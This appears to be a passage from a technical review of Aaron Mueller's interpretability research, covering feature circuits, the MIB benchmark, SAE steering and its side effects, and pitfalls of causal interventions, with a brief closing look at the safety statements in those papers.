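This is a strong objection to the claim that features give much smaller circuits. It probably also weakens the neuron comparison for SHIFT, which relied on neurons of the earlier kind. It is weaker evidence that people can understand the neurons. In studying how Llama identifies Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and selected 23 whose descriptions, written by another language model, were especially meaningful. They accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The older human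 ratings don't establish whether people can understand these neurons either, because they covered a much smaller model and apparently few or no hidden neurons.

Some single neurons have a clear role. For most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing the activation of one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

### Ambiguous sentences and shared grammar

Mueller has also used features to study how models handle ambiguity. "The horse raced past the barn" can end there if the horse did the racing, or continue with "fell" if somebody raced the horse. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), Hanna and Mueller looked for the features that determine which continuation of such a garden-path sentence a model favors.

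Many of the important features were related to sentence structure, but some reflected shortcuts unrelated to syntax. Most of the active features supported one reading, while others supported the alternative at the same time. The model seems to represent both readings and give them different weights. This would be hard to establish with a behavioral test, because a model that represents only one reading and a model that favors one of two can produce the same next word.

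The models didn't reuse these features when they answered follow-up questions about the sentences, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model misread the sentence.

Mueller's multilingual work also moved from neurons to more abstract representations. The 2022 study had found shared agreement neurons in one multilingual model and few in the other. In 2025, Brinkmann, Mueller and their co-authors studied grammatical concepts shared across languages and intervened on the shared representations. They reported predictable effects both when a model worked in a single language and when it translated. The effect on translation makes the interlingua hypothesis plausible.

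To test that hypothesis, Brinton and colleagues ranked attention heads with the same gradient shortcut that Marks and colleagues had used for features. To rule out that the top heads simply help the model write fluent text, they repeated the measurement with pairs of sentences in which neither was the correct translation. The effects of the top ten heads were about five times as large with correct translations as with these pairs in Llama, and about four times as large in Aya.

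The link between these heads and grammar is much weaker. Disabling them reduced the models' preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages, but only by about 1% in Llama and less in Aya. Disabling random heads had a slightly smaller effect in Llama and a larger one in Aya. The consistent direction of the effect, though not its size, is some evidence of shared mechanisms.

Unpaired text helped Llama almost as much as translation pairs when translating Xhosa into English, but much less than pairs when translating English into Xhosa. For English into Xhosa, Llama's BLEU score rose from 1.39 to 2.49 without pairs and to 4.25 with them. TinyAya did slightly better without pairs in that direction, though all of these scores are very low. When the team repeated the experiment with German and Thai, which Llama already translated well, neither kind of training consistently improved translation.

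## Tests of interpretability methods and the standards he argues for

An explanation of how a model works can be convincing and still be wrong. A researcher might find a feature that is active whenever a text mentions France, label it "France", and never notice that it has no effect on the model's answers to questions about France. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues complained that most studies invent their own tests and compare a new method only with similar ones. They called for standard benchmarks, and Mueller helped build one the following year.

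### MIB

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One track is for methods that find circuits and the other for methods that find a single concept. Both tracks use four tasks:

- finishing a sentence with the right name (if Mary and John are out shopping and John hands someone an apple, that someone is Mary)
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
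- multiple-choice questions about an object's color, with the answer stated in the prompt
- grade-school science questions from a test set called ARC

The concept track also has questions about cities. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a fifth that the team trained to contain a known circuit.

In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections between a model's components by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1% of connections, then 0.2%, and so on up to all of them. Each time, it gives everything else the values from a different input and computes the circuit's faithfulness, f, where 1 again means a match with the whole model. Two scores summarize the results, where k is the share of connections kept:

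CPR = area under the curve f(k)

CMD = area between the curve f(k) and the line f = 1

The scores conflict when a circuit does better than the model. If a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, f might reach 1.5. This raises CPR, which suits a researcher looking for the components that help. But it makes CMD worse (the best value is 0), because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. Both scores cover many circuit sizes, so researchers can't improve a result by choosing the size that scores best.

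The table gives CMD for some of the methods. The last column, for the model with the known circuit, measures how well a method ranks the true connections above the others. Higher is better, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, harder science | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
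| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG-inputs performed best overall, followed closely by EAP-IG-activations, the averaged-gradient shortcut from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors without intervening, usually performed far worse.

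The ranking is less clear in the last column, which covers the only model where the right answer is known. The winner only tied with information flow routes there. A good CMD therefore doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right connections, although one specially trained model is weak evidence. Exact patching, which measures every effect directly, did worse than chance on this model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections are removed at once.

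In the concept track, the researcher starts with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. For 17 + 25, one step might be carrying the 1. The researcher takes the features that supposedly hold the carry and sets them to their values from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the hypothesis and the choice of features are both right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer, averaged here over the model's layers.

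| Concept | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice (Gemma) | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| A city's continent (Gemma) | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| A city's country (Llama) | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carrying the 1 (Llama) | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) had an advantage because it uses the hypothesis to construct its features, while the other methods could only use the hypothesis to choose among existing ones. Autoencoder features were no better than neurons, a more awkward result for Mueller, who had co-led *Sparse Feature Circuits*. But the concept track doesn't test whether people can understand the features. It also supplies the hypothesis in advance, whereas autoencoders are most useful when the researcher doesn't have one.

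On Gemma, every method scored about 30% on carrying the 1, which is no better than chance. The methods may have failed, or Gemma may not add that way, and the benchmark can't show which.

### The 2025 shared task

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the workshop's contest based on MIB received ten methods from only four teams, three of which entered the circuit track.

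One team averaged the rankings of several existing methods. On the names task, this raised CPR for GPT-2 from 1.85 with EAP-IG-inputs to 2.43, and for Qwen from 1.63 to 1.88. Another team, which included two of the organizers, recomputed each connection's effect on resampled data and dropped connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. Its CMD scores matched or beat the best earlier method in four of nine cases and were slightly worse in four others. In the ninth, Llama on multiple-choice questions, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

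The organizers' claim that all entries matched or beat the strongest baselines is too generous. The third team's method, which scores whole paths through the network, had a CMD of 0.57 on the names task for Qwen, not far from the 0.72 of a random ranking. The averaging team also covered only three of the 11 model-task combinations, so it is hard to know how widely its gains apply.

The only team in the concept track added non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama, its simpler version raised the score for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for its continent from 75% to 84%, but did not raise the score for carrying the 1. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method that is flexible enough can find almost any concept, including one the model doesn't have. In that case the method has learned the concept itself, but it still scores well on the benchmark. They ask for more controls, which seem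 necessary for the scores to remain meaningful.

### Steering and its side effects

If a feature represents a concept, increasing its activation while the model generates text should make the concept appear in that text. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features had done poorly at this on AxBench, a steering benchmark. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. Researchers usually choose a feature by the text that activates it, but a feature that detects a concept in the input doesn't necessarily control it in the output.

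To tell the two apart, they first computed which 20 tokens each feature's direction favors most. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," raised the feature strongly, and looked at the listed token that the model now ranked highest:

output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

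For example, a feature in layer 8 detected the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying the feature had no useful effect, and amplifying it further made the model write "school" over and over. Amplifying a feature in layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. In both Gemma-2 models tested, input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores were high in the last third. Few features scored high on both.

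When they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, the average number of listed tokens per generated text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This test is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and success. AxBench is more independent because it uses another language model to judge whether a text contains the concept, reads well and follows the instructions.

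| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, which needs data for each concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published numbers. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. Even these gains may be overstated, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so the filter seems to drop the difficult concepts rather than find better features for them. The other methods' averages include every concept. Asking the model for the concept also worked about twice as well. Arad and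 colleagues do make a good case that the output score predicts which features will steer.

Choosing a set of features is still difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that adding more of the top-ranked features did not consistently improve steering. Some random mixtures that included lower-ranked features did better than the top-ranked features alone.

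A feature that steers well can also change things it shouldn't. For *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They trained several types of autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Judged by correlation, the features looked cleanly separated, since most tracked only one concept, although capturing a concept well generally took about ten features.

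The team then set the feature that correlated best with a concept to five times its maximum activation. A classifier on the model's last layer measured how much the log-odds of every concept changed:

selectivity = |change in the target| / sum of |changes in unrelated concepts|

A score of 1 means the target changes as much as all the unrelated concepts combined, and scores can go higher. The table gives the average for three types of autoencoder, with the best single result in parentheses. Two of the concepts were weakly correlated (0.1) in the training data for these autoencoders.

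| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, the basic type | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-K, which keeps a fixed number of features active | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| SSAE, trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |

These scores look worse than they are, because the sum covers seven to nine unrelated values, such as "past tense" and "fantasy". A typical unrelated value changes a little under half as much as the target at a score of 0.29, and about 15% as much at 0.84. Changes of that size are still a serious problem for anyone who wants to change only the sentiment of a text.

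Raising two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects come from each feature affecting several concepts by itself, not from features interacting. Showing that two features operate independently therefore doesn't show that each controls only one concept.

The two steering studies are compatible because they measure different things. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov tested whether the intended concept appears in good text, and the later study measured what else changes. In the later study, Mueller and colleagues also compared output features, chosen by their estimated effect on the output, with features chosen by correlation. The output features generally produced much larger changes and slightly lower selectivity in two small models, on sentences from a simple grammar.

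### When an intervention misses a cause

In most of his experiments on model internals, Mueller changes a component and checks whether the output changes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two ways this can mislead.

Redundancy can mislead researchers who test causes by removing them one at a time. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, stopping one child changes nothing. Someone using this test would conclude that neither rock mattered. Something similar happens in language models, where "backup" attention heads take over when researchers disable the head that normally does the job.

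The other concerns chains of causes. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder didn't save the hiker's life. Similarly, a component can affect an important later component without having a measurable effect of its own on the output. A circuit that includes only components with a measurable effect on the output will leave out the earlier component.

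Mueller showed this with Pythia's circuit for continuing number sequences. In the original version, a feature that promotes the next item appeared in layer 3 with nothing leading to it. He reran the method to explain that feature's activation instead of the model's output. He found features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers and then into features for increasing sequences. This is a single example with hand-labeled features, but it fills a gap in the earlier explanation.

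He recommends using more varied data, switching components on as well as off, and keeping some components that affect only other components. He concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated the kind of redundancy in the two-rocks example in large language models. Components usually add to one another's effects, and when they do, testing them one at a time still detects each one.

MIB provides mixed evidence for Mueller's argument. Exact patching, which tests one connection at a time, did badly on Qwen, as his argument implies it would. But a method that considers many connections together didn't perform best either. MIB also only partly follows his advice about varied data, since three of its four main tasks use artificial, repetitive sentences.

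### Matching the method to the purpose

A researcher can analyze a model in terms of neurons, attention heads, whole layers or learned directions. In the survey, Mueller and colleagues argue that the best choice depends on the goal:

- To explain a behavior without a prior hypothesis, start with small units such as autoencoder features, despite their cost.
- To check a specific hypothesis, use a method like DAS to search for a group of directions that fits it. This can't reveal a mechanism that nobody thought of.
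- To find where something happens, neurons, heads or layers may be enough.

MIB's results support the second recommendation, since DAS performed best when the hypothesis was given, but they provide little evidence about the first. In the survey, Mueller and colleagues also urged researchers to look for non-linear units, and results from the shared task have since shown both the appeal and the danger of doing so. The journal version, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), focuses on language models, while the 2024 version covered neural networks in general.

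The 2024 version describes the field's aim as an algorithmic understanding of a model, which it equates with a complete causal account of how the model will generalize. In *Missed Causes*, Mueller writes that a more modest explanation may sometimes be best, namely the smallest set of features that shows whether a model makes the right decisions in the right way.

Mueller also thinks methods should account for position and time. Most circuit methods treat a component as equally relevant at every word. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), Haklay, Mueller and their co-authors scored components separately at different positions. Because sentences vary in length, they divided each into labeled parts, such as the subject, and compared matching parts. Their circuits offered a better balance between size and faithfulness. MIB's concept track also lets entrants choose which word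 to intervene on in each example.

*Priors in Time* (2025), by Lubana, Mueller and others, makes the related criticism that autoencoders treat each word's activations as independent of earlier ones. Its alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits an activation into a part predictable from the earlier text and a part that is new. The method handled garden-path sentences better than standard autoencoders. This result fits Mueller's interest in how the interpretation of a sentence changes word by word, but it doesn't show that the new features would do better on MIB or have fewer side effects in steering.

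### Outside criticism

Some critics think the field's main weakness is statistical. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a 2025 paper, reports that a component's measured effect varies widely between inputs, and that methods for finding circuits amplify this variation. Mueller's circuits are generally based on averages over many inputs, which can hide the variation. Some of it may be real, since a model can use different mechanisms for different sentences. A circuit should still come with an estimate of how much it would change with new data. The shared-task team that resampled its data partly addressed this.

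*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. It argues that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives. Some of Mueller's work already includes such checks, including the GPT-2 with random weights in the 2021 agreement study and the random circuits in MIB, though neither measures the uncertainty of an individual explanation.

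### Statements on AI safety

Mueller and his co-authors comment only briefly on AI safety in these papers. The impact statement in *MIB* says that better interpretability methods will advance current approaches to safety, many of which involve locating something inside a model. It adds that these methods could help people defeat safety measures. The steering paper by Arad and colleagues warns that steering could bypass a model's safeguards.

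In a more concrete example from the survey, a model might refuse a request because it recognized toxic content, or only because the request mentioned a particular demographic group. Mueller and colleagues write that the first kind of refusal is much more likely to generalize safely.

None of these passages contains an estimate of the risk from advanced AI or a policy recommendation. Mueller co-wrote a survey of language researchers' beliefs, but its results show the respondents' views and aren't evidence of his own.
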